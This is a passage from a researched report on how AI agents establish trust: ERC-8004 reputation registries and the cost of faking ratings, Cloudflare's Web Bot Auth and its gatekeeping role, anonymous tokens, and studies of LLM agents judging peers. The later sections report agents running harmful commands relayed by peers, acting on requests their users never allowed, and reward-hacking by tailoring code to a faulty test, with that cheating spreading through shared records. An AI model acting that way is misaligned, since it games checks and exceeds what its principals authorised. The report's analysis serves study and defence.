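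Earlier drafts restricted feedback more. In De Rossi and colleagues' design, a supplier authorised the customer's feedback when it accepted a job. The later draft on Ethereum's site kept this authorisation requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100. One contributor to the forum thread asked for the requirement to be removed, arguing that it discouraged feedback without stopping false identities. The version that went live has neither the requirement nor the score limit.

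The permission would have done little against false praise, because Alder could have authorised its own fifty invented customers. But it would have stopped strangers from slandering Birch. However, a dishonest supplier could withhold permission from any customer who seemed likely to complain.

### What people registered

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined the registries on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, from their launch in early 2026 to 13 May. The Validation Registry was not in use on any of them.

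| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no reference to a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 74% | 59% | 91% |
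| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing those of flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Only about 12,000 (7%) of the roughly 173,000 registered agents had both a valid registration file and a declared service, and a declared service may not work. More than half of the agents registered on Ethereum had no registration file. The same description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all on BSC.

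Empty registrations are not necessarily fraudulent, since an owner may be reserving an identity for later. Bulk registration by one account can also be innocent. An account associated with the Nookplot platform registered 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. The number of registrations is therefore a poor guide to how many agents are active or how many people run them.

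### Ratings without a common scale or evidence

The standard lets reviewers record star ratings, percentages, response times, revenue in dollars, or yes-or-no answers in the same field. Tags indicate what each number measures, but the registry does not enforce a scale for any tag. On Base, all 957 ratings tagged "miner-vouch" were 1, and all 2,946 tagged "trade" were 0.

Suppose Birch receives ratings of 100 for quality, 1 for having a reachable website, and 1,640 for its revenue in dollars. The average, about 580, is meaningless. Averaging only ratings that share a tag does not always solve the problem, because the ratings tagged "review" on Ethereum mixed a five-point scale with a 100-point one. For the 159 agents rated on both BSC and Base, the two scores were almost uncorrelated.

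Reviewers can attach a proof of payment or a reference to a task, but the registry does not require or check either, and hardly anyone supplies them. Because some reviewers may have been real customers who left the evidence out, the researchers looked for payments of the kind used by x402, a system that lets agents pay for services over the web. Only 6.2% of the reviewers on Base had ever sent one.

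This does not prove that the others were never customers, because they could have used a free service or paid from another address. Better evidence is that 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no registration file at the end of the study, so the registry gave customers no way to reach them.

Individual records can be just as uninformative. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page in an explorer for the registries, shows an agent on Ethereum with a score of 100 for privacy and a comment that audited implementations of ERC-8004 increase confidence. The explorer also shows the same score and comment posted a day earlier for a different agent on Base. The comment praises the standard and has nothing to do with either agent.

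### What it costs to change a score

Suppose a relying party averages all of Alder's ratings, and Alder has *n* of them with a mean of *m*. If no rating can exceed 100, the number of perfect ratings needed to raise the mean to a target τ is

$$k=\frac{n(\tau-m)}{100-\tau}$$

Alder has ten ratings averaging 80 and needs ten more ratings of 100 to raise its average to 90. At the median fee on Base of $0.0027 per rating, the new ratings would cost 2.7 cents in total. One address can submit all ten, since the registry does not limit repeat ratings. On Base, one reviewer rated the same agent 1,181 times.

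The deployed registry has no practical upper limit, so a single rating *v* is enough:

$$v=(n+1)\tau-nm$$

For Alder this is 11 × 90 − 10 × 80, or 190, and it costs about a quarter of a cent. The same method can lower a competitor's score.

| Change in the average | If ratings must be from 0 to 100 | With no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten ratings, from 80 up to 90 | Ten ratings of 100, for 2.7 cents | One rating of 190 |
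| Ten ratings, from 80 down to 50 | Six ratings of 0, for 1.6 cents | One rating of −250 |
| 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 down to 90 | 171 ratings of 0, for 46 cents | One rating of about −15,275 |

The last row uses the record of the most-rated agent in the study. Even with a limit of 100, someone could undo much of its advantage for less than the price of a coffee. On Ethereum, where fees are about twenty times higher than on Base, Alder's ten ratings would still cost only 55 cents.

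The researchers compared these costs with the payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of one rating. That total is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, because it covers past income, most of it presumably earned honestly. The typical agent was hardly worth attacking. But the cost of a false rating does not rise with the size of the deal, so a supplier that asks for $1,900 in advance would still pay only a quarter of a cent for one.

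### How reliable the reviewer flags are

A new address normally needs some currency to pay its first fee, so the researchers looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing each reviewer's first funds back through the chain of senders to their origin. They flagged reviewers with the same origin and also linked addresses across the three blockchains.

This method could flag strangers, because many people get their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, a company that sells it to large numbers of customers and sends it from a few shared wallets. The study excluded smart contracts as funders, but exchanges commonly send from ordinary accounts, which the test includes. Neither the study nor its appendices mention removing known exchange wallets or give a false-positive rate.

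The effect could be very large. Suppose all 618 reviewers on Ethereum were honest strangers, and each had received their first funds from one of 200 exchange wallets chosen at random. The chance that a particular reviewer shared a wallet with nobody else would be

$$\left(\frac{199}{200}\right)^{617}\approx 4.5\%$$

The test would therefore flag about 95% of them. The real figure of 74% can be read as the share of false reviewers only if exchanges funded few of them.

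On Base, 770 ratings came with a claimed proof of payment, and flagged reviewers wrote 713 of them. The payment code matched a real transfer in 669 of the 770, so at least 612 of the flagged ratings had a matching code. The reviewers may have staged the payments or copied other people's codes, but some may have been paying customers whom the test flagged by mistake.

The behaviour of the largest groups is much better evidence of coordination. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. They gave a score of 70 in 73% of their ratings and posted 6,295 ratings in their busiest 24 hours. Unrelated customers of an exchange would not behave like this, although an automated monitoring service might.

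On Base, one operator funded 80 addresses through a smart contract. Each address gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of them then did nothing more. The main test can produce false positives, but it can also miss groups like this one because it does not count smart contracts as funders.

The percentages of agents left without ratings are uncertain because they depend on the same flags and vary between versions of the study, one of which gives 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%. Even so, a simple average is useless on BSC and Base because of the large automated groups and the lack of evidence behind most ratings.

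### The designers' reply

The designers never meant the raw average to be a trust signal. Their draft on Ethereum's site already acknowledged that false identities could inflate an agent's reputation. They expected others to build services that rate the reviewers, so that relying parties could choose whose ratings to count. The researchers sent their findings to the standard's proposer and revised the study after receiving a reply. In the revised version, they accept that ERC-8004's designers deliberately left scoring and protection against false identities to outside systems.

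The current standard also requires anyone who requests a summary score to name the reviewers it should include. *erc8004 0.4.0*, a software library's documentation on docs.rs, describes this requirement as a defence against Sybil attacks and spam. A careless developer can easily defeat it, because another registry function returns all of an agent's reviewers and a program can pass that whole list into the request.

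According to Singh, the designers decided not to publish an official score because participants in the early discussions feared that a single number would encourage monopoly and manipulation. Cheng and Friedman's result also supports this decision, since it shows that scores need a starting point when anyone can create identities.

That starting point is hard to find. On Base, the average reviewer has rated 9.3 agents. If the booking agent trusts 20 typical reviewers, they cover at most 186 of the 28,592 rated agents, or less than 1%, so filtering leaves nearly all rated agents with no ratings. Ines had the same problem with a hotel abroad. It arises when strangers first meet, which is the case the standard was meant for.

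Ratings from other agents are of little help. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a separate analysis of the Ethereum registries, found that agents rarely rate one another and that most ratings come from ordinary accounts.

Most firms would therefore use a service that filters the ratings for them. Quicknode (2026) already applies its own reputation formula in its explorer, and a project called Helixa scores agents from 0 to 100. If many relying parties adopt the same service, its operator becomes a trust authority. It would have less power than Moltbook's operator, because the underlying records stay public and a competitor can score them differently. But a firm that reads only the final score still relies on an intermediary.

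One participant in the forum thread proposed renaming the standard from "Trustless Agents" to the more modest "Registry for Service Endpoints and Trust Metadata", which describes what is running today more accurately.

### Repairs and the parties they depend on

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends six changes. The ones that work without a trusted party do little to stop someone who can create addresses freely.

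| Change | What an attacker can still do | Who must be trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Hide agents that lack a working registration file | Write a valid file for a false agent | Nobody in particular |
| Define a scale for each tag | Lie within the scale | Whoever defines the tags |
| Use a median or trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence | Create more addresses | Nobody in particular |
| Require evidence of a payment or task | Pay itself | Nobody for direct payments; the operator if an escrow service holds the money |
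| Make reviewers risk a deposit | Avoid detection | Whoever judges disputes |
| Limit influence per person or company | Borrow or buy identities | Whoever verifies identities or groups addresses |

The purely technical changes achieve little alone. For example, if Alder has ten honest ratings of 80, using the median stops a single rating of 190 from having any effect. But eleven ratings of 100 raise the median to 100, and they cost 3 cents, plus the small cost of funding eleven addresses if each may rate only once.

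Payment-backed feedback is stricter because it excludes people who have never spent anything. Contracts can check the payment on the blockchain, so in principle no company has to vouch for it. The study recommends checking that the money went to the rated agent's registered wallet and that the payment came before the rating.

That rule would exclude most of the payment-backed ratings that exist. Of the 669 ratings on Base whose payment codes matched a transfer, 668 led to a single address belonging to the Agent Commerce Protocol, an escrow system that holds a customer's money until the supplier has done the work. The system then sends the money to a payout address, but none of the payout addresses matched a wallet registered under ERC-8004. To link a payment to an agent, the registry would have to rely on the escrow system's records.

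A proof of payment also does not show who ultimately paid. Alder can give money to an invented customer, have the customer buy a booking from Alder, and reuse the money for the next booking. With direct payments, this costs almost nothing. If an escrow service charged 1%, fifty false bookings at $1,900 each would cost Alder $950, half of what it could steal from a single real customer. A higher fee would deter more fraud but also make honest trade more expensive.

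Some developers already link ratings to settled deals. In the forum thread, Assay Protocol's developers say their escrow contract posts a rating after each successful settlement. The rating is the supplier's score under Assay's own formula, so anyone who uses it relies on Assay's judgement of what counts as good performance.

Deposits again need somebody to judge misconduct. A proposal in the same thread would send disputes to a human jury, to validators with deposits of their own, or to a vote. Someone could use false identities to manipulate a vote unless voting power depended on money. Another developer built a connection to an automated dispute process that anyone can settle, but according to the developer's description, only an authorised relayer can submit a case. Whoever controls the relayer can therefore block a case from starting.

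Limiting each person's influence is the most direct defence against false customers, but also the one that relies most on a trusted party. The study suggests grouping addresses by funder or by verified identity. Grouping by funder could count thousands of genuine customers of one exchange as a single rater, while an attacker with accounts at several exchanges would still count as several, so someone would have to maintain a list of exceptions. Verified identities avoid this problem but require an issuer, which is consistent with Douceur's argument.

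However, verified identities need not be public. *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes credentials that let reviewers rate agents without revealing their own addresses. This would protect reviewers' privacy. ERC-8004 ratings are public and permanent, so if the firm rates Birch from an address that a competitor recognises, the competitor learns which supplier the firm uses.

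Companion standards also divide between centralised and decentralised approaches. ERC-8126 would have specialised providers verify agents and give them risk scores, so relying parties would have to choose which providers to trust. ERC-8107, a proposal on Ethereum's site, adapts the PGP web of trust to agents, so a newcomer would again need acquaintances to vouch for it before others could trust it.

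### The standard since June 2026

The main rules had not changed by September 2026. Singh wrote that month that the standard was still a draft, and advised developers to count only ratings that come from known customers or include proof of payment.

The registries have spread to more than twenty blockchains, but reputations do not move between them, so an agent with a long record on Base starts with none on another chain. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal from May, would combine an agent's identities and scores across chains. The study advises against sharing scores until each chain can protect its own, because false ratings from the least secure chain would otherwise affect an agent's reputation everywhere.

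The Validation Registry's developers withdrew it from the official release to rework it with specialists in secure hardware, according to Singh. Teams that need independent checks now arrange them through individual companies, such as EigenCloud.

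## Web Bot Auth and who admits agents to websites

ERC-8004 helps an agent choose a supplier, but the supplier must also decide whether to let an unknown agent into its website. When the booking agent asks Birch's site for room prices, the site is the relying party. The visitor could be a customer's agent or a program that copies every price for a competitor.

Websites have mostly identified programs by their user-agent strings or network addresses, and Cloudflare explains why neither is reliable. The user-agent string is a line of text in each request that names the program, but anyone can copy it. A program's operator can publish the network addresses it uses, but several customers of a cloud company may share an address, and addresses change over time. In May 2025 Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, in which the program signs each request instead.

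### One signed request

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google. Suppose the firm publishes its agent's public key at agent.firm.example, and the agent visits birch.example.

1. The agent writes its request and adds three headers, lines of information that travel with it. One gives the address where the key is published. Another lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires, and the fingerprint of the key. The third contains the signature.
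2. The agent signs at least the name of Birch's site and the address of its own key.
3. Birch's server reads that address. If it has no stored copy of the key, it fetches a file from a fixed location on agent.firm.example over an encrypted connection.
4. The server picks the key with the matching fingerprint and checks the signature and the dates.
5. If everything matches, the server logs the request under agent.firm.example and applies Birch's rule for that address.

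The two sides need no earlier contact, and no third party has to approve the agent.

Web Bot Auth identifies the agent by its address rather than its key. The firm can publish a new key next to the old one and later remove the old one, and Birch will still recognise the agent. In the fully decentralised version of the booking, Birch would not have recognised the agent with a new key. The trade-off is that Web Bot Auth depends on the web's certificate authorities. An attacker with a false certificate for agent.firm.example and a way to redirect the connection could give Birch's server a different key.

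The server must also store each key together with its address. Suppose the server for Birch's site has stored Alder's key. If the server looked up keys by fingerprint alone, Alder could sign requests with its own key but give agent.firm.example as its address. Birch would then blame the firm for Alder's requests. The firm could not stop this, because the server would never fetch the firm's file.

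The simplest signature covers the site's name but not the page or the content of the request. Anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to another request to the same site until it expires, so a signature from a price enquiry could be used to order eighty rooms. Meunier and Major's example signature lasts just over three hours, and they recommend a maximum of 24 hours. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check whether it has received a signature before. An agent can prevent a copied signature from being used for a different request by signing the page address and the content too.

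Web Bot Auth has no revocation mechanism. If someone steals an operator's key, the operator can only remove it from the file that lists its keys and wait for each site to refresh its copy. With daily refreshes, as in the draft's example, the thief may be able to use the key for up to another day. If a site cannot reach the file, it keeps the keys it has, because otherwise one outage would cancel an operator's keys everywhere.

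### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the holder of a key published at agent.firm.example signed the message. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) compares this to knowing who is at the door without knowing whether to open it.

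Browserbase, which provides web browsers for AI agents, writes that signing lets it "assert the good intentions" of its customers' agents. A signature can prove that Browserbase made this assertion, but not that it is true.

The protocol also doesn't stop an operator from whitewashing by moving to a new address. Meunier and Major designed it for honest agents that want to be recognised. An operator can also create many identities easily. In one variant, every path on a domain can be a separate address, so the owner of one domain can have a thousand addresses. If Birch allowed each address 100 requests an hour, that owner could send 100,000. Birch could limit requests by domain instead, but the operator could buy more domains cheaply.

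A missing signature is not evidence of bad conduct. An unsigned request may come from a person or a program, and Meunier and Major write that their draft gives sites no grounds for treating it differently. Birch therefore needs its own records or somebody else's list to judge conduct.

### Lists that anyone can publish

Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a format for such lists, developed with Amazon's platform for AI agents. A registry in this format is a text file with one key address per line. Anyone can write one and put it on a website or send it by email. One publisher might list research crawlers and another shopping agents. A site can load several lists. It fetches the keys from the agents' own addresses, so list publishers never handle them.

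An agent can also publish a card listing its operator's name, a contact address, its purpose and its expected request rate. The operator writes the card itself, so the card is weak evidence of how the agent behaves.

Cloudflare's own list of trusted agents is the only one that its announcement describes as available. The announcement mentions volunteers who already maintain lists of network addresses and crawler names, so independent lists of agents are plausible. But whoever publishes such a list has to investigate complaints and keep it current, and a company that already filters traffic for many sites has more evidence to work from and more reason to do the work. In September 2026, the list format was still an individual proposal that the standards group had not adopted.

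Sites can also check signatures without Cloudflare. Edge Network, a smaller company, offers a service for this but describes adoption as "early and uneven". Google signs only some of its agent's requests, as Rijo reports, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on network addresses.

### Cloudflare's list and its default settings

Requests to a Cloudflare customer's website reach Cloudflare's computers first, where Cloudflare can block them. Cloudflare (2026) states in *Your site, your rules* that more than 20% of web domains are behind its network. Hogg and Hwang (2025) give a similar figure for websites in *Cloudflare’s Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper*, but also write that over 82% of the web uses Cloudflare to detect bots. These figures are incompatible, and elsewhere in the article 82% is Cloudflare's share of the market for bot detection, which is much more plausible.

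Cloudflare has long kept a list of "verified bots", such as search engine crawlers. In August 2025 it added a category for "signed agents", which sign their requests and act mainly for individual users. In *The age of agents*, Lee named the first four partners: ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare's own browser service for agents joined the same day. By October 2026, Cloudflare's *Verified bots* policy page covered both bots and agents.

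Operators must register the address of their keys with Cloudflare before their agents can join this list, according to Rijo; a valid signature alone is not enough. Cloudflare therefore requires prior contact, although the protocol lets parties deal with each other without it.

Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. Until July 2026 it let all verified bots in by default, but now a verified bot gets in only if the site allows its category. Since 15 September, the default for new domains has blocked agents that act for people, and crawlers that collect training data, on pages with advertisements. Search crawlers still get in. Site owners can change all these settings.

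The rule about advertisements may not affect the booking agent much, since few hotels put other companies' advertisements on their booking pages. Being unlisted could matter more. Suppose the agent compares 50 hotels and a fifth of them use Cloudflare with its default settings. If Cloudflare recognises the agent as an unverified bot, about ten hotel sites will block it, and there is a 20% chance that the best offer is at one of them.

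### Whether this makes Cloudflare a gatekeeper

The blogger positiveblue, in *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, objected in 2025 that a list run by one company is "vendor approval not an internet protocol". A month before signed agents existed, Hogg and Hwang had made a similar argument about Cloudflare's blocking of AI crawlers. They feared that one company could decide on its own which crawlers were offenders, and that most sites would keep its defaults. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, written for the Agent Community, accepted that signing requests was the right method but thought the approval process favoured Cloudflare's business.

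Cloudflare replies that it provides information and site owners decide. In *BotBase for Operators*, which announced Cloudflare's new application system in August 2026, Laxman repeats that the decision is "ultimately up to the individual site owner". In November, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced further tools for owners to manage personal agents. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the tools, so its documents are most useful where they support the critics.

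Any Cloudflare customer can submit a bot through the company's dashboard, so an operator needs an account with the same company that reviews its application. Nemethi complained that applicants had to meet a traffic threshold. Cloudflare's earlier *Verified Bots Policy* did require more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains, which a twelve-person firm's agent would be unlikely to reach. The October 2026 page does not list this requirement, so the objection seems out of date.

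Cloudflare requires an applicant to identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. The automatic checks that Laxman describes cover only the first requirement. They test whether the bot is already listed, whether its name is distinct, and whether its signature or network addresses are genuine. Cloudflare judges abuse from what it observes, such as excessive requests or attempts to evade a site's rules. Some of its grounds for removal are broad. For example, it can remove a service for having unpatched vulnerabilities, which many honest services could have at some point.

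Laxman writes that a rejected applicant will see the reason and how to fix the problem. According to an October copy of Cloudflare's policy page, however, the dashboard does not show the reason, and applicants should contact support. One of the two must be wrong or out of date. Applicants can correct a submission and try again, but the policy page describes no appeal to anyone outside the team that made the decision. PPC Land notes that Cloudflare has not published a target time for reviews. Cloudflare's public list shows the bots it has accepted but not those it has rejected. By contrast, Google published its reasons when Chrome stopped trusting Entrust.

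Cloudflare calls the list a "global allowlist" on its policy page, which is close to how critics describe it. In its July post, Cloudflare called losing trusted status across its network "a deterrent with teeth". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that it only informs site owners, because losing that status is a strong deterrent only if many owners follow Cloudflare's judgement.

Site owners make the final decision, and Cloudflare's list does not bind sites outside its network. But an owner who never opens the settings gets Cloudflare's defaults, and one who wants to admit "verified agents" relies on Cloudflare to decide which agents those are. The agent's operator has even less choice. Birch can switch to another certificate authority that browsers accept, but it cannot choose a different list for the hotels it wants to visit, because each hotel chose its own filter.

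Cloudflare also competes with some of the parties it judges, as Google does with other certificate authorities. It runs a browser service for agents, and Fortune (2026) reports that it offers them identities and payment wallets. None of the sources documents Cloudflare unfairly rejecting a competitor, but outsiders would struggle to find such a case because they cannot see rejected applications.

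### How open the standard is

Web Bot Auth was in use well before it had any formal status. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, approved a working group for it in October 2025. The group's target for submitting its specifications was 30 April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, but it adopted its first document only on 1 September. By then, Cloudflare had been using signatures to verify bots for fourteen months. In October 2025, Cloudflare (2025) also announced that Visa and Mastercard would build on the protocol to help shops recognise trusted shopping agents.

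An open working group lets others change the design, and the September draft meets some of Nemethi's demands. The draft accepts several signature algorithms and lets an agent publish its keys at its own address instead of in one company's directory. It still has no standard way for an agent to show that its principal authorised a purchase, and it adds no rules of its own against reusing signatures. Meunier and Major deliberately exclude authorisation, delegation and the exchange of opinions about agents. A trust authority gets its power from these functions, so an open standard for signatures does little to spread that power.

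### Many users behind one agent

A signature identifies the service that sent the request, but one service may act for many people. Suppose the firm replaces its own agent with a hosted one that has 100,000 other customers. If 50 of them test stolen credit cards on Birch's site, their requests carry the same signature as everyone else's. Blocking that signature stops the 50 but also turns away the firm and nearly 100,000 honest customers. Cloudflare itself notes that blocking an attack from an agent platform could also block people who just want to order pizza.

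On 5 November 2026, Cloudflare's *Agents aren't humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposed a way to tell apart users who reach a website through an agent. As described in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare starts from the principle that a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a person who comes through an agent as if that person had visited directly. The proposal sets out four levels of user identity and a "Hashed User ID" that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare plans for a new Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies, but has not named the coalition's members.

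The argument reflects the interests of Cloudflare's paying customers, who are mostly websites. Nearly all of the 14 problems it lists are problems for websites. Cloudflare also writes that agent traffic may soon exceed human browsing but, as Rijo points out, gives no figure for agent traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) puts automated traffic at more than half of what reaches its sites, but that figure includes crawlers and other programs that do not act for a particular person.

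How much privacy the user loses depends on how the operator makes the ID. A hash hides the original data, but the same input always gives the same result. If the operator hashed only the user's email address, Birch could hash every address in its customer list and look for a match. If the operator used the same ID at every site, Birch and Alder could compare their logs and learn that the firm had asked both for prices. Cloudflare could follow one user across the fifth of the web that it filters.

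An operator can avoid most of this by hashing the account number with a secret and the site's name. Birch and Alder would then receive different IDs for the same customer. Birch could still connect all of that customer's visits to its own site, including those without a login. A person using an ordinary browser can usually prevent this by deleting the site's stored data, but a user of the hosted agent could not change an ID that the operator assigns.

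The ID also makes Birch depend on the operator's honesty. Birch cannot tell whether two IDs belong to two people, or whether the operator gave a blocked customer a new one. If accounts are free, a blocked customer can also get a new ID by opening another account.

A small firm that runs its own agent has a different privacy problem, because an address such as agent.firm.example identifies a business of perhaps twelve people at every site the agent visits. Users of a large platform are harder to single out because they share its address with many others. Cloudflare acknowledged in July that its earlier proposal, which forwards the name of the party behind a request, may not work beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and that small sources of traffic need privacy.

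### PACT and anonymous tokens

Sites can limit abuse without recognising individual visitors. On 22 June 2026, Cloudflare announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which it is developing with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) describes anonymous tokens that would prove that a visitor is a person or an authorised agent. The group plans to submit the design for standardisation. An independent draft, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), would also let sites separate wanted from unwanted agents without linking a request to a particular sender.

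A simple system of this kind could use the disguised signatures that Friedman and Resnick proposed for once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. The issuer knows who each user is and signs 100 disguised tokens a day for them. The user's agent removes the disguise and uses one token per request. Birch can check that a token is genuine and unused, but even with the issuer's help it cannot tell which user received it. The 50 card thieves could send at most 5,000 requests a day between them, and Birch would not have to block anyone else. But Birch could not ban a thief after the first stolen card, because it could not recognise the thief's next token.

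| What Birch receives | What it can do about one thief | What it learns about an honest user | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform's signature only | Block the whole platform | Which platform the user chose | The platform, to control its own users |
| The signature and a user ID | Block that ID | Which visits came from the same account | The platform, to assign IDs honestly |
| An anonymous token | Limit the number of requests | That an issuer approved the user | The issuer, to limit tokens per person |

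Anonymous tokens protect privacy but do not determine who may issue them. TechRadar reports that PACT's token for people would draw on "contexts that have authentic relationships with people". A company where someone has held an account for years could easily vouch for them, while a person with few accounts might have nobody to vouch for them. If most sites accepted tokens from only a few large companies, those companies would decide who could browse without extra checks, even though they could not see which sites anyone visited.

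## How language-model agents judge one another

A signature can show the booking agent who sent a message, and a registry can supply ratings, but the agent must still decide what to believe and what to do. In models such as TRAVOS, the agent uses a fixed formula to decide. An agent driven by a language model often reads the evidence as text and forms its own judgement, so the quality of its local trust depends on the quality of that judgement.

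### Requests from other agents

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 language models would run harmful software on their own machines. Seventeen did so when the command was in the instructions they received directly, 15 when it was in a document they had looked up, and all 18 when another agent passed it on. Most of the models obeyed whatever the source, so the peer changed the outcome for at most four of them. The peer also belonged to the same system, so the models had more reason to trust it than they would have had to trust a stranger.

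In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), live agents complied with most requests from people who were not their owners, and in one case disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked suspicious, so they seem to have judged the request more than the person making it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern across 16 models. The rate at which agents carried out requests their users had not allowed was similar whoever the named sender was, and was 48% when the sender was a friend.

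Rank may matter more. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents were more likely to comply with unsafe requests when they played the lower-status role. In an open network, any agent can claim a high rank.

An agent can doubt a peer and still do what it asks, which fits Jøsang's distinction between reliability trust and decision trust. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) used a game in which one player sends money to another, and most models sent more to humans than to other agents.

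*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested rules to stop agents from doing favours for one another outside the intended workflow. When told to send requests only through an administrator, agents stopped asking resource owners directly, but owners still acted on requests they saw in a shared channel. Rules that limited what the helper could do worked better than rules about where to send requests.

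### Recognising a liar

An agent that relies on witnesses has to work out which ones are lying. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only the reports of four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. When the scout lied often, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while accuracy fell to about 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models.

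A second test required the opposite skill. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts favoured the right option. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right.

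Making agents more sceptical would help with the liar but could make the second problem worse. If four peers praise Alder and a fifth reports that Alder cancelled a booking, the fifth may be a lying competitor or the only one with relevant experience. The booking agent can't settle which is true by distrusting peers in general or counting their votes, so it needs to ask what each peer's opinion is based on.

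### How cheating spreads

Agents also learn from their peers what conduct is acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, preregistering the design and analysis. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it tailored its code to pass the faulty test.

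Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, and 7% of its agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 agents that shared a record of each member's earlier code. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

A third of the agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone that received this sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not receive it.

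The next table combines several experiments with the same model, so small differences between its rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| A cheat with no label, with the same warning | 20% |
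| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The warning named the faulty test and repeated the rule. It worked well only if the system had not already accepted the cheat. The reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw its decisions still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an accepted cheat seems to give permission, and because any cheat, even a rejected one, shows them a method that passes the test.

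Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, without any labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but only to 12% when the honest agents posted warnings. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

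Imitation may not explain all of that difference. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. Cheating also depended on the task. About a third of the 9,167 agents in the networks worked on a second problem, and none of them cheated.

The habit of cheating lasted mainly within a single conversation. Vaid moved agents to a different problem where the record was still blank. Of those that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated there too, while the rate was 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so restarting an agent removed most of the effect.

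Models differed widely. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so no developer's models are reliably better.

Vaid tested only programming, but similar records exist in trade. Suppose several firms' agents share a log of their bookings, and one agent gets a discount by falsely claiming that its firm belongs to a trade association. If the log marks the booking as successful, other agents may take that as approval of the false claim and repeat it. Their reputations would not suffer, because the log would mark those bookings as successful too.

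### When everyone leaves the checking to others

A group of agents can also fail because each assumes somebody else is responsible. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team in which one project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals.

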